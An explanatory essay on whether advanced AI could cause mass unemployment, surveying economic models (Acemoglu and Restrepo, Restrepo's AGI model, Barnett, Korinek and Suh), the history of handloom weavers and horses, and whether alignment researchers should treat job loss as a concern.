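# Whether advanced AI could cause mass unemployment, and whether alignment researchers should be concerned about it

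## What mass unemployment is and how economies have absorbed automation

Technological unemployment is the loss of paid work to machines. Economists have argued about how long it lasts, and for whom, since at least 1821, when the economist David Ricardo reversed his earlier view and concluded that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. In the two centuries since, most displaced workers, or their children, have found other work. Progress in artificial intelligence has reopened the argument. Earlier machines took over some of the tasks that make up a job and left the rest to people, but several AI companies now aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can.

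Forecasts of how advanced AI would affect jobs diverge sharply. In *The AI Labor Debate*, written for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) reports that some people expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, others expect gradual change over several decades, and others expect AI to create more work than it removes. The gloomiest forecast is mass unemployment, a large and lasting shortage of paid work on the scale of a depression rather than an ordinary recession. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether mass unemployment should be one of their concerns.

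### Four measures of the labour market

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that has no job. In the United States it reached about 25% in 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, and 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis. In November 2026 it was 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

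Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. People who stop looking are no longer counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 57 have jobs, 3 are looking and 40 are doing neither. Unemployment is 3 out of 60, or 5%. If two of the three searchers give up, it falls to 1 out of 58, which is under 2%, and participation falls from 60% to 58%. Participation can also fall while the unemployment rate stays the same, for instance when many people retire.

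Something like the first case may have happened in the United States in November 2026. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers shed 6,000 jobs but the unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a point, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Participation fell by 0.1 point to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). However, the economist Guy Berger argued in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that the labour force is probably not shrinking yet, and pointed out that the share of prime-working-age people with a job had held at 80.7%. That share is a useful check because it does not depend on whether people without jobs are still looking for work.

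Real wages measure how much an hour's pay can buy. They can fall while nearly everyone keeps a job. Rainey notes that over the year to November 2026, US hourly pay rose 3% and prices rose about 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less while unemployment was low.

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, as wages, salaries or benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. People often take a falling labour share to mean falling pay, which is a mistake. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from an identity that ties the two together:

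wage = labour share × (output ÷ hours worked)

If output per hour rises by 20% and the labour share falls by 10%, the wage rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If output per hour rises by 10% and pay stays the same, the labour share falls by about 9% even though nobody has lost their job. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered the share raised output enough to more than offset the effect on wages. Their result assumes competitive markets. When the share falls because firms use market power to keep more of the proceeds, the fall directly reduces pay.

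The US labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Federal Reserve's Barr said in a speech that it had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The decline therefore began about twenty years before AI chatbots came into wide use.

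### How automation changes the demand for labour

Much of this debate uses a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they describe three forces that affect the demand for labour. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it, and this displacement effect lowers the demand for labour. Automation also makes production cheaper, which can raise the demand for labour through the productivity effect. The industry may sell more and hire people for the tasks its machines cannot do, or its customers may spend what they save on other things, so that other industries hire. The third force, the reinstatement effect, is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. It always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share.

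New tasks have historically been a large source of jobs. Tawil notes that about 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But the three effects don't necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades, before the current generation of AI. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly than before.

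Automation can raise output per worker while reducing employment. In an example from Tawil, a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four automated kiosks and one employee to supervise them. That employee handles four times as many customers as each cashier did. But employers decide whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, and a second attendant would add almost nothing. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) makes the general point that wages and employment follow this marginal productivity of labour, which automation can cause to diverge from average productivity.

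In the hopeful case, automation raises output and the workers it displaces find other work. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013). A hot dog takes 2 units of labour to make and a bun takes 1, so an economy with 30 units of labour can make 10 hot dogs in buns. A machine then cuts the labour needed for a hot dog to 1 unit, which frees 10 units. If half of the freed labour moves to buns and the other half keeps making hot dogs, the economy makes 15 hot dogs in buns and everyone is still employed. If workers receive the whole product, the pay for each unit of labour rises from a third of a hot dog in a bun to a half.

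The result depends on people wanting the extra hot dogs. If they wanted only ten, 20 units of labour would be enough and a third of the workforce would be idle. Demand for a single product is often limited in this way, which explains the loss of checkout jobs to the kiosks. The lump of labour fallacy is to assume that demand is limited in the same way across the whole economy, so that there is a fixed amount of work and every task given to a machine leaves less for people. Yudkowsky replies that people still have unmet wants. Plenty of households would hire a cook or a maid if they could afford one, and maids became rare because they got better job offers elsewhere.

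Farming is the standard evidence that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed. In Yudkowsky's round figures, farmers fell from 95% of the population to 2% over about four centuries in developed countries that still feed themselves, and the other 93% are not unemployed. The case is strong but has two limits. First, the share of farmers fell by an average of less than a quarter of a percentage point a year, slowly enough that much of the change could take place between generations. Second, even if the amount of work isn't fixed, new wants create jobs for people only if employers choose people to meet them.

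### Spinners, weavers and horses

The British cotton industry went through a good case and a bad one within a few decades, and Acemoglu and Johnson have gathered the figures for both. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour. Crompton's mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted versions cut it to 300 by about 1795. People who had spun at home lost that work. But the large supply of cheap yarn created more work for weavers, because weaving was still done on handlooms. Weaving was also easy to learn, so many former spinners took it up, and the two decades from 1780 were a golden age for weavers.

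Then factories began to install power looms. Over the next years the handloom weavers and the cotton factory workers, most of whom were spinners, fared as follows:

| | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| Number in 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| Weekly pay in 1806 | 240 pence | 121 pence |
| Weekly pay in 1820 | 99 pence | 124 pence |

The handloom weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers did. Their real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when it was about a quarter of its golden-age level. A parliamentary committee later reported that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food (averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat) around 1800, but only 103 pounds around 1820. Yet there were more handloom weavers in 1820 than in 1806, and there were still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. Their numbers collapsed only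 after that, so an unemployment rate, had anyone compiled one, would have missed most of the harm.

Overcrowding probably caused part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, since almost anyone could enter the trade. Pay had already been falling for years by 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms. Mechanisation left the weavers with few other jobs to move into. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, inventors had already mechanised spinning, and no other industry was growing fast enough to take in hundreds of thousands of people. Some weavers also preferred their independence to factory discipline, though Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work.

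They also stress that workers had little political power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Real wages across the economy stayed roughly flat until at least the 1820s. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, and what he learned in these years is probably why he changed his mind. He wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work of labour, there would be no demand for labour.

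The timing of the Industrial Revolution makes this history less reassuring. In a reply that Yudkowsky added to his essay, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the machines date from the 1770s or 1780s, but the big wage gains for British workers came only from the 1840s. That is more than fifty years of trouble in the labour market, longer than most working lives. Wages did eventually rise, but too late to be much comfort to a weaver who was thirty in 1810 and would have been at least sixty by the 1840s.

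Horses did worse than the weavers. Once cars and trucks arrived, machines could do all of the horses' work better, and, as Yudkowsky puts it, the value of that work fell below the horses' cost of living. The human equivalent is a market wage below the subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a person can live. Jobs might still exist in principle at that wage. The comparison is clearly imperfect, because horses could offer only physical strength and could not learn a trade, own shares in a car company or vote. People might also still earn a living through comparative advantage, which means giving up less other work to do a task than a machine would, even if machines do every task better.

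Displaced workers fared better when they could move into other work. Spinners moved into weaving because no machine yet wove well, and farm families moved into factories and offices over generations. Weavers had no similar trade to move into, and Acemoglu and Johnson date the widespread creation of new tasks in Britain to after about 1850, too late for them. The effect of AI therefore depends largely on whether displaced workers can move, within their working lives, into tasks that AI won't soon take over too. Narrow AI leaves such tasks, but AGI by definition could do them as well. We can't determine what would happen then from the record of earlier machines, because none came close to that ability.

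### Two separate questions

Whether advanced AI could cause mass unemployment is a question about economics, technology and the speed of change, separate from whether alignment researchers should make it a priority. Someone may expect enormous job losses and still leave them to economists and governments. Governments could, for instance, provide a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Someone may also think job losses minor compared with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Yudkowsky thought mass unemployment unlikely because he expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI, to come first. But a researcher who believes that people hold power partly because others need their work has a reason to worry about mass unemployment even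 if every unemployed person receives a comfortable income.

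## Whether people would still be hired if AI were better at every task

People often hire others to do work they could do better themselves. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still employs one, because his time is better spent making deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing because the work a secretary gives up to type is less valuable than the venture capitalist's deal-making. Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs for the same reason, even if AI surpassed them at everything.

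### How comparative advantage works

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or give 10 lessons with an hour of compute (computing capacity), while a person can write 1 report or give 1 lesson in an hour. The AI is better at both tasks, but it could write 10 reports with the compute it uses for one lesson, while the person could write only 1 report in the time a lesson takes.

If the person switches from reports to lessons for an hour, the economy loses 1 report and gains 1 lesson. AI can then give one fewer lesson, which frees a tenth of an hour of compute, enough for 10 reports. The economy ends up with the same number of lessons and 9 more reports, so the person should teach.

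Once AI gives lessons too, nobody will pay a person more for a lesson than the price of the tenth of an hour of compute that could replace it. An hour of the person's work is therefore worth $20 if compute costs $200 an hour, and $1 if compute costs $10 an hour, even though their comparative advantage is the same in both cases. Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the principle can be used to work out who should do which task to get the most output, but not what anyone earns.

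Smith argues that people could still be paid well because compute would stay valuable, since there would always be a more valuable use for it. In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor for an appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200, but using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human sees the patient.

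One reply is that people who can make more AI don't have to choose between two uses of it. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay by a researcher of gradual disempowerment (the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people), argues that this drives the opportunity cost of AI to zero. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society will spend more on whatever AI does best, which pushes the value of compute back up.

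Recent chip prices give Smith some support. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out and the world had far more compute. Renters were paying $2.74 an hour for one in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But prices have been high for only a few years, during a boom. Before that, according to Trammell, the value of computation halved every 18 months.

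Smith never claimed that good jobs were guaranteed, and when he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that the argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do that, but a shortage of energy or land would not, because people need both. He thinks horses disappeared from cities because they competed with motor vehicles for scarce urban land and human care. AI owners could likewise bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent this, and he favours some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres use.

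His doctor example also leaves out what happens as compute grows. The more engineering AI does, the less another hour of engineering is likely to be worth. If its value falls to $1,000, AI will start seeing patients as well, and the human doctor will be worth the going price of a fifth of a gigaflop. Steve Newman objects more broadly, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail when AI is strong enough. A formal model makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

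### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which compute can do all work and keeps growing. For each type of work, he writes:

work done = human hours + (compute ÷ α)

Here α is the amount of compute needed to replicate an hour of human work. In the example above, α is a tenth of an hour of compute for a lesson and a hundredth for a report. If AI can't do the work at all, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every type of work, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch in jobs such as therapy, and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute each earn what they add to output.

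Restrepo then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. It might include arts and crafts, hospitality and design, though the boundary depends on what people want in future.

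He concludes that AI will eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which might lead you to expect AI to write all the reports and people to give all the lessons. An example with invented numbers shows why AI would eventually give some lessons too. Suppose customers buy packages of one lesson and ten reports, and people have 1,000 hours of work to offer. If people spend all those hours teaching, they give 1,000 lessons, and AI needs 100 hours of compute to write the 10,000 reports that go with them.

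If compute grows to 1,000 hours and AI still only writes reports, it can write 100,000 of them, but customers have a use for only 10,000. Spending 450 hours of compute on lessons and 550 on reports is better, because it makes 5,500 complete packages. People still teach, but AI now teaches too. Restrepo points out that the theory of comparative advantage never required both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods and its costs set their relative price.

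After that, human labour and compute simply add up. A human hour saves a tenth of an hour of compute, so 1,000 human hours are equivalent to 100 hours of compute, and the economy produces:

packages = 5 × (hours of compute + 100)

Restrepo's general formula has the same form, with an extra term for any supplementary work that only people do. Before AGI, additional machines could make workers more productive and so raise their pay. In this formula, another hour of compute adds five packages but doesn't change wages. The table follows the example from an economy without AI to one with a lot of it.

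| | Packages produced | Pay for a human hour, in packages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 91 | 0.09 | 100% |
| AI can only write reports, 1,000 hours of compute | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| AI can do both tasks, 1,000 hours of compute | 5,500 | 0.5 | 9% |
| AI can do both tasks, 10,000 hours of compute | 50,500 | 0.5 | 1% |

In the last two rows, pay stays the same while output grows about ninefold, so the labour share falls towards zero. The same happens in Restrepo's model, where workers earn the value of the compute needed to replicate their most compute-intensive skill, and the rest of the economy's growing income goes to the owners of compute. Pay for supplementary work can't stay above the cost of automating it, because firms would then automate it. A waiter might therefore keep the same job for life without sharing in the economy's growth.

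The labour share might take a long time to get close to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. On those figures, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, a tiny fraction of the human workforce. He also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible. However, a brain's capacity is a poor guide to how much compute a job needs, and many jobs may need far less.

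### Whether workers would be better off than before

Restrepo also concludes, more cheerfully, that average wages would be higher than before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they could produce 1% of what the whole workforce produced before. If that were more than they earned in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output. Their pay in the AGI economy must therefore be at least as high as it was before AGI.

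The comparison is with an economy that has no compute, so in the table, pay rises from 0.09 of a package in the first row to 0.5 in the last two. But today's workers already use computers, and some earn more because they do the parts of a job that computers can't. The second row is an extreme version of their position, where reports are so plentiful that they are free and teachers receive the whole value of each package. When AI learns to teach, output rises more than fivefold, but the teachers' pay halves.

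Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's paper. They think it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, and they cite research showing that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Even in Restrepo's own model, people with a scarce skill lose the extra pay that scarcity gave them once AI can do the last task in which that skill was scarce. Smith cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task. Restrepo's result is also about total wages, so some workers could lose even while the average rises.

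His argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AGI would still need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid AI owners for them. Restrepo acknowledges this. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast discussion of his paper, consider it a serious weakness. Benzell compares the zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and make a living from the wood there, which fails if AI has already used the wood. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total income from wages and land would still rise. But people who own no land could still end up poorer.

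Thompson and colleagues also question two of the assumptions. Workers might receive less than they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, and compute may not keep growing as it has. Yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can partly make up for slower growth in compute. Slower growth would delay the economy Restrepo describes, perhaps for a long time, but wouldn't make it any better for workers once it arrived.

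They also doubt that compute can replace people in every job. For example, an athlete's effort is part of what a sports audience pays for. Imas told Patel about an experiment that measured this kind of preference, in which researchers asked people how much they would pay for an art print. Participants offered much more for a unique print if it was made by a person rather than by AI. When the researchers said there would be 500 copies, participants offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI print. They seem to have valued a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens.

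Preferences like these could keep many people in work. A doctor, for example, might hand over the paperwork and diagnosis to AI and still be the person patients want to talk to. Whether such jobs would make up much of the economy is harder to say. Trammell compares us to a Mongolian of the distant past who assumes that people will soon have enough yurts, yogurt and transport, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people found many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. He expects the same to happen again, though he thinks it could go either way.

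### Why a wage might not be enough to live on

In the tutoring example, the fall in the price of compute from $200 to $10 makes no difference to a teacher who buys only lessons and reports. The price of a package falls from $40 to $2, so an hour's pay still buys half of one. But the teacher also needs food and housing, which require land. If the price of land doesn't fall along with the price of compute, $1 an hour won't buy much food or housing.

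Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, builds a case for very low wages on scarce inputs like land. He uses a standard formula for output:

output = technology × labour<sup>a</sup> × capital<sup>b</sup> × land<sup>c</sup>

Because the exponents a, b and c add up to 1, doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. But the amount of land is fixed, so if AGI multiplies the workforce and investment multiplies the machines and buildings, each additional worker has less land to work with and adds less output.

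The size of the effect depends on the exponents. With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital multiplies the wage by 1,000<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.5. Doubling technology would cancel that out. The fall is steeper if the AI workforce grows faster than everything else. If labour grows tenfold while capital and land stay fixed, the wage drops by about 60%. Barnett thinks this could happen because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be an enormous undertaking.

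He also thinks AI might speed up innovation enough to keep wages up for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because innovation has physical limits. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each addition to the AI workforce lowers wages again.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and the shortage of workers pushes wages back up. If an AI system needs less energy than a person to do the same work, the AI workforce can keep growing even after wages fall below human subsistence. A person could then have a comparative advantage in some task and still not earn enough from it to buy food.

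In 2025, Barnett guessed that there was roughly a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, attributes these figures to economic models, but they are Barnett's personal estimates. They also reflect factors outside his formula, including customers' preference for people and laws that protect human workers. The 20-year figure depends on how soon AGI arrives and whether the AI workforce then outgrows the supply of factories, roads and other capital. Limits on innovation can't justify it, because they might be centuries away.

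Other economists start from similar theory and expect the opposite. After going through Restrepo's paper, Benzell gave a 71% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and a more than 90% chance that labour's share of income would fall a long way. Both could happen, because a small share of an enormous economy can still be a good wage. But his wage estimate is hard to reconcile with Barnett's. They differ mostly because of judgements about scarce resources and human-only work that neither can test yet.

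People whose wages fall below subsistence could still live on other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, with income from investments, property and government payments replacing their wages. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They acknowledge that people who own almost nothing could be left out, and their forecast assumes that human owners will keep their property once AI does all the work.

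### How low pay becomes unemployment

Economic models often assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), for example, AI that only matches average human competence and coordination cuts specialists' pay by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, but employment doesn't fall. Cheap AI increases output and lowers its price, and people accept the lower wages. Britain's handloom weavers did much the same when their pay collapsed after 1806.

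In practice, several things can stop people from working at the wage on offer, most obviously a legal minimum wage. Suppose the minimum is $10 an hour. When compute costs $200 an hour, a school can pay a teacher $20 and do no worse than with AI. Once compute falls below $100 an hour, AI can give the same lesson for less than $10, so a school that hires a teacher at the minimum wage loses money compared with using AI. When compute costs $10 an hour, the school loses $9 for every hour the teacher works. The teacher is then unemployed, although still able to give a good lesson. Dillon notes that some people with cognitive disabilities in Western countries are already in this position, because the wage employers would offer them is far below the minimum.

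Abolishing the minimum wage would make it legal to hire the teacher for $1, but few people would take the job. Unemployment benefits might pay more, or the bus fare might cost more than an hour's wages. In a country with generous benefits, many people might stop looking for work, and a collapse in wages would then mainly reduce labor force participation. In a country with no minimum wage or benefits, people with no other income would have to take whatever work they could get, so unemployment might stay low while poverty spread.

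Employers may also decide that a person isn't worth hiring at any wage. Comparative advantage assumes that the two sides can trade at little cost. Patel suggested that future firms might organise production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways that people can't follow. Fitting a person into such a process would take time and introduce errors. Trammell agreed, and added that one slow or unreliable step can delay the whole product or lower its quality. If an hour of the teacher's lessons is worth $1 and checking it costs the school $2, the school is better off without the teacher even if the teacher works for free.

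This would cause mass unemployment only if pay fell below the legal minimum, or below what people will accept, in most of the jobs that displaced workers could do. If it happened only in teaching, teachers could look for other work.

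## How far automation must go before wages fall

Wages don't necessarily fall when machines start taking over tasks. In the tutoring example, teachers' pay rose while AI could only write reports, and halved once it could teach. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages across a whole economy as machines go from doing none of its tasks to doing all of them.

### Why wages first rise and then fall

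Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine would need to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises as computers improve, and only people can do the tasks above it. Below the threshold, a unit of capital (such as machines or compute) does as much work as a unit of labour.

The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is worth little unless the economy also does more of the others. Extra architectural drawings, for example, are of little use without more builders. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. At an elasticity of ½, which Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, a 10% rise in the relative price of a task reduces its relative use by only about 5%.

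Suppose the economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, and machines can do a share s of the tasks. If we count all the tasks together as 1, each automated task gets K ÷ s units of capital and each remaining task gets L ÷ (1 − s) units of labour. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as the human tasks get the smaller amount. The two amounts are equal when:

K ÷ s = L ÷ (1 − s), which gives s = K ÷ (K + L)

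With 4 units of capital and 1 of labour, the turning point comes when machines can do 80% of tasks. When they can do half, each automated task gets 8 units of capital and each human task gets 2 units of labour. At 80%, both get 5. If machines could do 90% and people did only the remaining 10%, each human task would get 10 units of labour and each automated task about 4.4 units of capital. Employers would do better to move some people back into tasks that machines can do, where a unit of labour is worth the same as a unit of capital.

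With an elasticity of ½ and general productivity set to 1, the formulas up to the turning point are:

output = 1 ÷ (s² ÷ K + (1 − s)² ÷ L)

wage = (output × (1 − s) ÷ L)²

The table applies them to the same economy.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Earnings of a unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 80% |
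| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

The wage rises at first because machines make most things plentiful, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It peaks at about 2.6 when machines can do 55% of the tasks. After that, automation crowds people into so few tasks that the wage falls. Between the peak and the turning point, the wage drops by 62% while output rises by 38%.

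Wages can fall more suddenly, as in another of Korinek and Suh's examples, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and its tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 83% of the tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that further automation will be good for workers.

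The economist Robin Hanson described a similar pattern in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and they raise wages by complementing the people who do the rest. Later they take over most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage stops falling at 1.0 because a unit of capital never gets cheaper or better.

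That floor also explains how their result fits with Restrepo's finding that AGI would leave average wages no lower than in an economy without compute. Those two economies correspond to the last and first rows of the table, which have the same wage. Korinek and Suh also look at the rows in between, which are closer to today's economy. Their simulations start with machines already doing 61% of tasks. A worker could therefore be better off with AGI than with no machines but still much worse off than today.

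### The race between automation and investment

More capital delays the turning point. With 9 units instead of 4, labour stays scarce until machines can do 90% of the tasks, and the wage at 80% automation is 3.24 instead of 1.0. Investment can therefore protect wages, but it has to keep accelerating. To hold the wage at 2.0 while automation goes from 70% to 80% and then to 90%, capital has to grow from 4 units to 6.3 and then to 13.3. Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment can make labour scarce again.

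Korinek and Suh have changed how they state the condition for wages to keep rising. An earlier abstract said that wages could rise forever if there were enough extremely complex tasks. The abstract published by the National Bureau of Economic Research says they may do so if automation is slow enough. The two conditions are closely related, because when there are more very complex tasks, each improvement in computers makes a smaller share of the remaining work automatable. But the new wording does not suggest that an endless supply of human tasks is enough to protect wages. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, also says that wages may decline if automation is too fast, even if it never reaches every task.

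Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
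| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but some always remain human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, wages collapse to about 64% below their initial level. In the two AGI scenarios, wages then stay flat, while output eventually grows by 18% a year.

In the last scenario, wages recover because investment catches up and makes the remaining human tasks scarce again. Nine years is probably optimistic, since it depends on capital growing extremely fast. In an earlier model published by the International Monetary Fund, Berg, Buffie and Zanna also found that automation lowered real wages at first and later raised them, but that the rise could easily take generations.

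Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. In the first, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, which accounts for 10% of income. The fixed resource holds back investment, so labour stops being scarce after about 25 years even under business as usual. In the second, AI also automates research, and productivity grows so quickly that wages start rising again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't model them together, so it remains unclear which would be stronger.

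Society could also choose the pace of automation. Korinek and Suh calculate the path of automation that would maximise wage growth in the 20-year AGI scenario. On this path, automation proceeds normally until year 14 and then slows, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced.

Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. In one version of the model, each worker can do tasks only up to a certain complexity. Workers earn only what a machine would once machines can do every task they can do, while the others may earn more than before. At the halfway point in the table above, a worker who could do only automated tasks would earn 0.16, while everyone else would earn about 2.56. If automation keeps extending to more complex tasks, the well-paid group can shrink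 towards nothing while its pay keeps rising.

### How wages could fall earlier

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model to explore what might happen in the United States by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic, published it. In this model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62.4% of American workers. The scenarios are illustrations and have no probabilities attached.

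Their results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. They measure this by how much the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises by 1%. The table shows how far the average wage in 2030 is above or below the level it would reach without AI.

| | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 12% | 30% |
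| Average wage if capital grows by 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| Average wage if capital grows by 3% (their main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Average wage if capital is unlimited at today's price | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Average pay could thus fall behind when AI is involved in only an eighth of all work, if capital is scarce and automation saves little. Suppose a firm pays someone $100 to review a contract, and AI can do it for $95. The worker loses the whole $100, but the firm saves only $5, which creates little demand for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. The $95 goes to the owners of capital, and if capital is scarce, the extra demand raises its price for everyone. If AI did the review for $45, the firm would save $55, leaving much more to spend on things that people make.

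A shortage of capital might be temporary. Korinek and colleagues expect capital to adjust in the long run, and if AI never spread to physical work, the average wage would typically end up higher than without AI. Their model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which is a main reason they stop at 2030, so we can't use it to determine whether wages would still be higher under full automation.

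Even when the average wage rises, many people can lose pay or their jobs. Under the main assumption for extreme change, pay is 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive occupations and 33.6% higher in all others. Unemployment reaches 17.9% among cognitive workers and 11.9% overall. The overall rate is higher than after the 2008 financial crisis but less than half the peak of the Great Depression.

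How quickly pay adjusts determines how much of the damage is unemployment rather than lower pay. If cognitive pay could fall immediately, it would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, those who kept their jobs would earn 2.8% more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

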